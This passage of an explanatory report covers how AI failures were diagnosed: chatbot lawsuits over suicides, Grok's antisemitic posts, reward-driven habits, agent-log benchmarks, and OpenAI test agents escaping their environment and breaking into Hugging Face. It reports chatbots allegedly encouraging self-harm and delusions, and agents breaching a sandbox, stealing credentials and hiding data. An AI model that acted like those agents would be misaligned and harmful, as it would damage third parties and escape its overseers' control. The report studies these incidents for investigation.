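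The third bug shows how a developer can fix what it takes to be a root cause and still leave a deeper one. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and it added a workaround. Engineers later concluded that parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and so identified different words as most probable. In late August they corrected this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut the software used to find the most probable words quickly. That shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

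*Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, reported on 12 September that the company had identified the root causes of the bugs, more than five weeks after the first one appeared. Anthropic never reproduced the third bug on Sonnet 4 and withdrew the change there as a precaution, but its diagnosis of the other faults was much firmer than OpenAI's diagnosis of the GPT-4o failure. Anthropic still couldn't tell which users had relied on a worse answer or what harm that had done them.

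### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He later talked to it about suicide, and he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

The record of what ChatGPT wrote is extensive. In *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a strongly critical account, the public defender Orlins cites several figures from the complaint. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide to Adam 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The harm is plain and nobody disputes whose system it was, but the two sides disagree about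 whether the conversations caused the harm.

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the parents say ChatGPT encouraged their son and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market.

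One of the parents' arguments is based on when OpenAI changed its rules for the model. According to Orlins's summary, the company revised them in February 2025 and removed self-harm from the published list of content that ChatGPT could not engage with. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold. The timing fits the parents' account, but Adam might also have used ChatGPT more and talked about self-harm more if his condition was getting worse for other reasons.

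OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, which broke its terms of service. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* recounts the company's claims that Adam had told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made his depression worse. Edelson called the response "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

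Both sides could be describing the same conversations accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and do damage in the next. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the logs selectively, but OpenAI filed the fuller logs under seal, so the public can't compare them. Even the full logs wouldn't establish cause, because that depends on what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently or if he had never used it. His earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence that he was already at risk, but not that ChatGPT made no difference, because a product can make a vulnerable person's condition worse.

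Some of OpenAI's evidence also rests on what Adam told the chatbot about his family and his medication. His messages prove that he wrote these things, but a court would need medical records and testimony from people who knew him to find out whether they were true. These would serve the same purpose as an outside record in an agent failure.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 12 similar lawsuits, including Raine, be coordinated, and paused them until another judge could take charge. The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), records that OpenAI supported the coordination and Adam's father opposed it. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were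 arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a service, the stricter rules of product liability would not apply. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

A related case shows that one set of conversations can raise more than one question about cause. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's case as a duplicate, but the judge refused in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning that whether the model's behaviour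 caused her death may not be the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's.

The lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also concern decisions by OpenAI's staff. Eight months before the attack, the company's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account for gun violence, and OpenAI had deactivated it. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its public relations officials overruled them. OpenAI denies this account, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The company has also said it didn't know until after the attack that the alleged shooter had opened a second account. To explain a case like this, investigators would need OpenAI's internal messages as much as the chatbot conversations.

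OpenAI changed ChatGPT before any court had decided what caused Adam's death. Thubron reports that the company stopped the chatbot from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed some related restrictions a month later. A company can sensibly remove a danger before anyone has established how much harm it caused, as Replit did when it separated its databases. It is harder to know whether OpenAI's change worked, because there is no record of the deaths it may have prevented.

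### When the change history leads to the cause

The quickest diagnosis of a chatbot failure in this period came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to people on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length.

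xAI said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and ran ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether a fault goes away. They settled on three passages in the instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok go along with extremist posts in the same thread. The update had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled the chatbot, and xAI published its findings that Friday night, four days after the update.

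xAI had several advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone could recognise the fault from a single post, and the change that caused it was less than a day old. Engineers can also delete a line of instructions and test the result straight away, whereas they would have to retrain a model to test a change in its training.

But outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Before xAI published its explanation, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) had pointed to a different change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had edited Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The dates fitted quite well, and the edit resembles one of the old lines that xAI later blamed, so perhaps both contributed. xAI's ablations are a better kind of evidence than matching dates, but its statement gave only the conclusions, not the results. The Decoder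 was sceptical and pointed out that outsiders could see little of Grok's training data or of how xAI controls the model.

A change history is also incomplete if staff can bypass it. xAI blamed some of Grok's earlier offensive posts on employees who had bypassed its code review, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

A week later, xAI posted an explanation of two faults in its newer model, Grok 4 (quoted in Willison, 2025). When asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked "What do you think?", it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. Outsiders could trace these faults more easily because Grok 4 had used a search tool, a little like an agent, and its searches formed a small action log. The Decoder could report from the model's reasoning traces that it was searching Musk's posts on subjects such as immigration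 and abortion.

OpenAI took longer to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI noticed the pattern in November 2025, when the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies since GPT-5.1's launch. The increase didn't seem very alarming, and the company only returned to the matter a few months later, after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

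It then compared groups of users and found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in replies to people who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy replies mentioned goblins on average about 78 times as often as other replies.

OpenAI next compared how each reward signal used in training had scored pairs of outputs on the same task, one with a goblin or gremlin and one without. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This explained the goblins in Nerdy replies but not those elsewhere. So OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from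 Nerdy replies to others, helped by the reuse of the model's own outputs as training examples.

This diagnosis is more convincing than the one for GPT-4o because OpenAI tied the behaviour to a particular reward. It helped that a search for "goblin" finds nearly every case, whereas no single word reliably identifies flattery. OpenAI could also go back to saved training outputs and scores, which an ordinary list of product updates wouldn't contain.

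The diagnosis still came too late for the next model. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When staff noticed goblins in GPT-5.5 as well, OpenAI instructed its coding agent, Codex, to avoid mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) published the instruction the day before OpenAI explained it. The instruction addressed the symptom in Codex but did not remove the habit the model had learned in training.

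### Agents that produce worse work

Claude Code had trouble again in spring 2026, and this time the faults were in the agent's own software and settings. An action log would have helped less than it did with the deleted databases, because there was no single damaging command to look for. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April, after users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.
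- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the agent to keep its messages short, which made its coding worse. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

The combined effect looked much like the trouble in 2025. Different users had different problems at different times, and at first neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced them. Customers may have been angrier because they didn't believe the company was looking into the problems. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions, some felt "gaslit", and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

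The deleted reasoning is the most relevant of the three to anyone relying on action logs. Claude Code kept issuing commands but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen them, so it became forgetful and chose odd tools. A log would have contained all of those choices, but a strange command in one session could just as easily have been an ordinary mistake, and the bug was elsewhere in the software. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it.

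The short-message instruction had an even weaker effect. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Suppose an agent used to complete 70% of its tasks and now completes 67%. A tester would need nearly 3,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A person reading transcripts one by one would almost certainly miss it.

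Anthropic had kept the exact code changes, so it could have two of its own models review the faulty ones along with the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic is now giving its review tool access to more of the surrounding code.

An agent's mistakes, like a chatbot's, can also do harm through a person's choices. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent for a sales forecast, the agent reads last year's spreadsheet by mistake, and the manager orders far too much stock. Anyone who suspects the forecast can quickly find the wrong file in the log, which is more help than they would get from a chatbot that had made up a number. But the log doesn't show whether the manager would have ordered less with the right forecast. And if sales happen to be good that year, nobody may ever check the log.

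## Experiments on finding the step that caused a failure

In the forecasting example, somebody had to suspect the forecast before they could find the wrong file. In more controlled tests, researchers already know that a run failed. They give a language model the log and ask which step caused the failure. In 2025, models usually named the wrong step. The best results in 2026 are mostly between 50 and 60% correct, with lower scores on some long logs, and they depend a good deal on how the researchers decide which step is the right answer.

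### A five-step example

These experiments usually try to identify the decisive step. Naming that step involves a claim about what would have happened if the agent had got it right. Suppose a theatre cancels its matinee on Saturday 6 June and asks an agent to refund and email everyone who booked for it.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for Saturday matinees | M-114 (6 June, cancelled); M-115 (13 June, on sale) |
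| 2 | List the bookings for M-115 | 84 bookings |
| 3 | Add up what they paid | £2,016 |
| 4 | Refund all 84 bookings | 84 refunds made |
| 5 | Email M-115's customers about the cancellation | Error: M-115 is still on sale |

The agent made its mistake at step 2, where it listed the bookings for the wrong performance. The money went out at step 4, and the only error message came at step 5. If the agent had listed M-114's bookings, the later steps would probably have gone well without any other change. Agents often fail in this way. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a paper on diagnosing such failures, points out that the effects of an early bad decision may only become visible many steps later, and that an agent may not stop with an error as an ordinary program would.

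An investigator could also argue for step 4, because until then the agent could have noticed the date and started again. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines the decisive step as the first change after which the agent can no longer reach its goal. By that definition, the decisive step here is the refund. Both answers are reasonable, but a test that accepts only one will count the other as a mistake.

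### How well models read logs

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed them in the other 58.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways for a model to search a log for the mistake. The model could read the whole log at once and name a step, read one step at a time and stop at the first that looked like a mistake, or use binary search, repeatedly deciding which half contains the mistake and searching that half. According to figures that Naagarajan and Streif quote, reading step by step found the labelled step in 25.5% of the runs by algorithm-built teams, while reading everything at once found it in 12.5%. For hand-designed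 teams, the scores were 7.0% and 5.3%. The models scored this low even though they were given the correct answer to the original task.

Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, partly because a log contains far fewer agents than steps. When Naagarajan and Streif tested GPT-4o on the hand-designed teams, it named the right agent in 50% of runs and the right step in 17%. On the algorithm-built teams, it named the right agent in 43% and the right step in 30%.

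Always naming the last step, without reading the log, would have been right in 12.1% of the hand-designed runs, compared with 8.6% for the original paper's best step score on those runs. Systems built for the task have since done better. *AgenTracer*, for example, trained a small model on failures that its developers had located by rerunning them or had deliberately introduced. The model beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18%. The best published results that Naagarajan and Streif list are higher still, at 51.6% for the algorithm-built teams and 29.3% for the hand-designed ones.

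People's accuracy is harder to judge, because most benchmarks treat people's answers as correct. For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had four people with debugging experience label 841 errors in 148 logs of agents doing online research and fixing software. The annotators agreed closely on a separate set of 63 logs. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to give both the type and location of each error.

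But the TRAIL labels mark every error in a run, including any that didn't cause it to fail. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one labelled location in 81% of the 143 logs they examined. Two people could agree on every label in a log and still disagree about which error caused the failure.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied the types of failure rather than where they occurred. They analysed 150 logs and identified 14 types, which they grouped under system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that the human annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that language models labelled the larger collection of 1,642 logs.

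Those larger numbers deserve more caution. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models classifying whole logs of debates between agents could sometimes recognise a broad category of failure, but had difficulty linking a failure to a specific turn.

The failure types are still useful because they are closer to root causes than a step number is. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models won't be enough, since a badly organised team of agents can fail even if each agent is capable. In that case, correcting the decisive step would fix one run but leave the team just as likely to fail again.

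*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and attributes the poor results mostly to benchmarks that accept only one. The criticism of the scoring is fair, but it doesn't help an investigator who has to choose what to fix first.

### Failures made to order

Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by creating failures whose cause they already know. *Who&When Pro* takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, and introduces an error there. It contains 12,326 failed runs made this way.

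The drawback is that the introduced errors can look different from ordinary ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game for 30 steps. They trained a simple classifier that found the error every time, even though it scored the words in each step separately and could not check whether one step contradicted another. Two recent general models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, found the error only 58.8% and 57.2% of the time.

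The agent's written reasoning also gave away the faulty step, because it stopped there in all but one of the runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when they added reasoning to the later steps. The general models lost at most nine points, so their scores, though lower, are probably a better measure of their ability to diagnose a failure.

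The same experiment suggests how much less useful an action log is without the chain of thought. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 fell from 56–59% to about 11–15%. The drop might be smaller for other failures, because some of these errors were mainly in the reasoning. In one run, the agent wrote that a book was ready to be placed before it had found the book. It would be easier to see from the commands alone that an agent had deleted a database.

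AFTraj, another benchmark in Xu and Gao's audit, mixes introduced errors with failures that agents produced on their own:

| Method | Introduced errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 have the same overall score, but the classifier would be far less useful to someone investigating a natural failure. The source of the error may not explain the whole gap, because the types of task also differ between the two columns. All the coding failures, for instance, were introduced rather than natural.

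### What happens as logs get longer

Results on the two parts of Who&When suggest that accuracy falls as runs get longer. The best published score is 51.6% on runs by algorithm-built teams, which average about 9 steps, and 29.3% on runs by hand-designed teams, which average about 52.

Part of the drop occurs because a longer log has more wrong steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 12% of the time on the shorter runs and 4% on the longer ones. The best systems did about four times as well as chance on the shorter runs and seven times as well on the longer ones, but an investigator using them would still get the wrong step in about seven out of ten long runs. The teams also differ in ways other than log length, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

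Naagarajan and Streif found a sharper drop among 39 failed runs by an agent that handled simulated airline bookings. GPT-4o named the labelled step in all seven runs of up to five steps, but in only 6 of the 32 longer ones. It tended to choose an early step, whereas the label usually marked the point near the end where the agent gave up. In a very short run, those steps are almost the same. When the researchers explained this labelling convention to another model, its accuracy on the 39 runs rose from 5% to 31%, so part of the apparent difficulty with longer runs came from differing interpretations of which step to name.

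Longer investigations don't necessarily help either. Artificial Analysis, which evaluates AI models, tested them on the related task of diagnosing IT outages. The best model scored 47%. Some models took nearly three times as many turns as others, but the longer investigations weren't more accurate.

### Rerunning a failure with one step changed

A log can suggest which step caused a failure, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Researchers can test a hypothesis about the decisive step by restoring the system to its state just before that step, changing the action and letting the agent continue.

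*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this with 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop. The agents dealt with late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock, and the runs averaged 66 steps. Each of 13 models read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software repeated the agent's actions before that step, checked that every result matched the original exactly, and then substituted the proposed action. The original agent continued from there five times.

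The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any help, so Canale and Soulis also ran a placebo, in which they repeated the original action at the same step and let the agent continue another five times. The correction's score is its success rate minus the placebo's. If the agent succeeds in all five runs after the correction and in one of the five placebo runs, the correction scores 100% minus 20%, or 80 points. The placebo matters because agents restarted from random steps with nothing changed succeeded 27.7% of the time.

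The best model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). GPT-6 Astra averaged 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 36.1. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, which probably lowered their scores. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15 points when allowed to reason for longer. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

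In one run, the agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries and then sent an email that was incomplete or missing a required detail. The models disagreed about what to change:

| Proposed change | Success after the change | Success with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (nine models) | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
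| Look up a different order at step 34 (one model) | 1 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

The last proposal would have made things worse, and the model that suggested it evidently failed to predict this from the log. The first two both helped, so replay doesn't always identify a single cause. The lookup at step 34 came earlier, but the new email worked more often, so an investigator would have to decide how often a correction must work before it counts as preventing the failure.

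Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often each chose the step that the other models most often chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure instead of eighth. A benchmark based on agreement might therefore reward a conventional diagnosis more than one that fixes the problem.

A successful replay shows that changing an action can make the run succeed, at least in the test environment. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the change may not correct the earliest cause of the failure. Replay also doesn't explain why the agent made the mistake. In the theatre's case, listing M-114's bookings would probably fix the run whether the agent had misread the date or the search tool had put M-115 first in a confusing list.

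*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose its action again at a given step, then measures how much the range of outcomes changes, so nobody has to propose a correction. The paper checks this method on artificial examples with known causes, which is weaker evidence than a test on natural failures. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) goes further, claiming in its title that blaming a failure on earlier events in the run requires a rerun.

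Replay sometimes shows that no single step made failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures by agents handling simulated airline and shop customers. After each change to the database, they checked whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the right result. Only 66 of the failures (11%) included a change that made this impossible. In the rest, the agent left the task unfinished but still achievable.

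The step labelled as the cause of an unfinished task is usually the one where the agent gave up, which is normally near the end. On three sets of runs from the same airline and shop tasks, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, this rule did no better than chance. The share of failures with such a step ranged from none for one airline agent to 87% for an agent in a telecoms test. It also depended on how a decisive step was defined. For a coding agent, which was tested by applying the correct repair after each step, the share was 7.6% when the repaired software had to pass its tests and 52.4% when the test was only whether the repair could still be applied.

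### From benchmarks to real incidents

Most benchmark failures are wrong answers or unfinished tasks in which nothing valuable is lost. In the PocketOS case, people could start with the missing storage volume and look for the request that deleted it. The benchmarks give models no such starting point, so their results may understate how easily an investigator can find a damaging command. They probably better reflect how hard it is to work back from that command to the earlier mistake.

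People also know there is something to investigate when the damage is visible. PocketOS, for example, didn't need a detector to notice that its database was gone. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that could find 63% of failed runs while wrongly flagging 10% of successful ones. If only 1% of an agent's runs failed, about 94% of the detector's alerts would be false alarms.

In other ways the benchmarks are easier than real incidents. The models usually get a complete log, whereas Gupta's log of the Gemini CLI session seems to have lacked the full address of the new folder. Canale and Soulis could also restore their simulated shop exactly. Doing the same for PocketOS would require matching copies of the company's files, Railway's systems and Cursor's software. An analysis agent may therefore not match its benchmark score on a real transcript.

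Rare failures are a bigger problem for replay. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three new attempts at the same task. They also dropped cases where the agent often recovered after a restart. These filters make sense for a benchmark, because it is hard to measure the effect of a correction if the agent usually succeeds without one. But a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, such as deleting a database, would almost never pass them. When they tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 first attempts produced only three repeated failures, and all three were too unstable to use.

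A model that can explain a failure afterwards may be worse at preventing it. Canale and Soulis had five models watch the 62 failed runs from the beginning, without knowing how they would end. Each model could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as paying a refund. Of the four models that had also diagnosed the finished runs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points for its diagnoses but 30.6 when it watched the runs, perhaps partly because it often stepped in too early. The other three showed no clear difference, so this weakness may be specific to one model.

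No study seems to have compared how often people or models find the decisive step in runs with and without a visible side effect. Canale and Soulis's simulated shop includes refunds and cancelled orders, but they don't report separate scores for runs where the agent did damage and runs where it left something undone.

Naagarajan and Streif come closest, comparing how easy failures are to detect. In 82 failed runs the agent had made a wrong change to the database, and in 62 it had given up or changed nothing. Given one failed run and one successful run, their detector ranked the failed one as more suspicious about 90% of the time if the agent had made a wrong change, and 76% if it hadn't. This suggests that harmful actions leave clearer signs, though the researchers had only 21 successful runs for comparison.

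Their results on finding the step are less encouraging. On a set of 47 airline failures, 15 of which involved harmful changes, GPT-4o named the labelled step 32% of the time. This was better than always naming the last step, a rule GPT-4o hadn't beaten on the sets where agents mostly gave up. But GPT-4o did better than the rule here because the rule was much less accurate on this set. GPT-4o's own accuracy was no higher than usual.

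## The Hugging Face break-in reconstructed from outside records

In the benchmarks, a model diagnosing a failure starts with the agent's own log. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had no transcripts from them, only its own server logs and some others it recovered from a third party's machine. These logs were enough for it to work out in detail what the agents had done, but it needed another company's evidence to find out who was running them.

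### The break-in

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report that it switched off some safeguards for the test and that it intended to keep the agents off the internet. But the agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then took over a code-testing sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base.

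On Saturday 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets. They collected credentials (the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves) and used them to reach more servers. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands in one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

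### One action every 11 seconds

Hugging Face's fullest account of the break-in is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days later. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

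noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day, and dividing the time by the count gives the pace:

| Day (UTC) | Recovered actions | Average gap | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 seconds | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its systems |
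| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds | Using stolen credentials to reach the internal network and source code |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 seconds | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

If a staff member had needed ten minutes to reach a screen after an alert on 11 July, the agents would have taken about 53 more actions in that time. Reading all 17,613 actions afterwards, at one minute each, would take one person about 294 hours, or more than seven 40-hour weeks. Reading one action from each cluster at that pace would still take about 105 hours, almost as long as the whole campaign.

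Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the actions failed. This doesn't save an investigator much time, because it is hard to know which attempts mattered without following them up. The true number of actions is probably higher than Hugging Face's count, because Hugging Face counted only what it could recover, and OpenAI's report describes agents that reached Hugging Face without going through the sandbox on Modal.

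### Joining the logs

Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while trying to stop the intrusion. It matched the log entries to shell commands and to answers the agents had submitted to the test. It then compared the entries with its own platform logs, mainly from the machines that process datasets and from the API, which other programs use to communicate with the service.

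The sandbox logs fall between an action log and an outside record. They recorded what the agents did, but were stored on a machine that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. The agents also had full administrator rights there, so they could have altered or deleted entries. From 11 July, Hugging Face could check the sandbox logs against its own. It had much less to check them against for the first two days, before the agents entered its production systems. Those two days account for 4,914 actions, 28% of the total.

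Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had split up, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search found only 25% of the stolen secrets, such as keys and passwords. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the encryption key. If it had stopped at the simple search, it might have left many stolen credentials in use.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first public notice of the attack, describes how the company used analysis agents to read the log. The company first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the systems couldn't distinguish them from an attacker's. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2,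 an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log didn't have to leave the company.

Hugging Face estimates that this let it do in hours what would usually take days, but it didn't publish a comparison with human analysts. The saving is still believable because much of the work was decoding and sorting. A person can check a decoded command quite easily, since a wrong key normally produces gibberish. On the benchmarks, models did much worse at identifying which step had caused a failure, where a wrong answer can look as sensible as the right one.

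The hours also cover only the first analysis. The full timeline came out two weeks after the intrusion ended, and Hugging Face then corrected it. Dubach lists corrections to how long the agents had been inside, who had set up the sandbox on Modal, and how certain the company was that five datasets contained answers to the test. Most of these corrections concerned ownership and interpretation, which a model can't settle by decoding more commands.

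### Whose agents they were

On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the attack but not identify the attacker. It said the agents seemed to run on software built for security research, which was a good guess. It didn't know which model they used, and suggested either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted open-weight model. In fact, a commercial developer was running its own models with reduced safeguards. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported only an "AI agent framework".

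By then OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's report says it asked on 17 July whether the breach had affected that data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. OpenAI traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but at first had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. During the investigation, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been leaving in an account on another company's storage service. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled and replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them.

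Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account, along with the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory service. So its records did point to OpenAI. But a hostname found among an attacker's traces may belong to another victim, or to someone whose machine the attacker used, as with Modal's customer. Stolen credentials in a place where OpenAI's agents kept their files are much harder to explain innocently.

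The discovery still depended partly on luck. OpenAI says the activity that triggered the 19 July alert was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had done nothing to trigger an alert inside OpenAI that weekend, the two companies might have kept investigating separately for longer. Hugging Face might have traced the hostname to OpenAI, but it would still have had to work out whether OpenAI was responsible for the break-in or was another victim.

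The sandbox caused similar confusion, because investigators had a good record of the commands run on it before they had a reliable account of whose it was. When the press reported that the agents had accessed Modal's systems, Hugging Face amended its account to clarify that the agents had broken into a customer's application, not Modal itself. According to Dubach, Hugging Face later added that an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another hacking benchmark. The maintainers of ExploitGym had nothing to do with the application.

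### How many agents, and why

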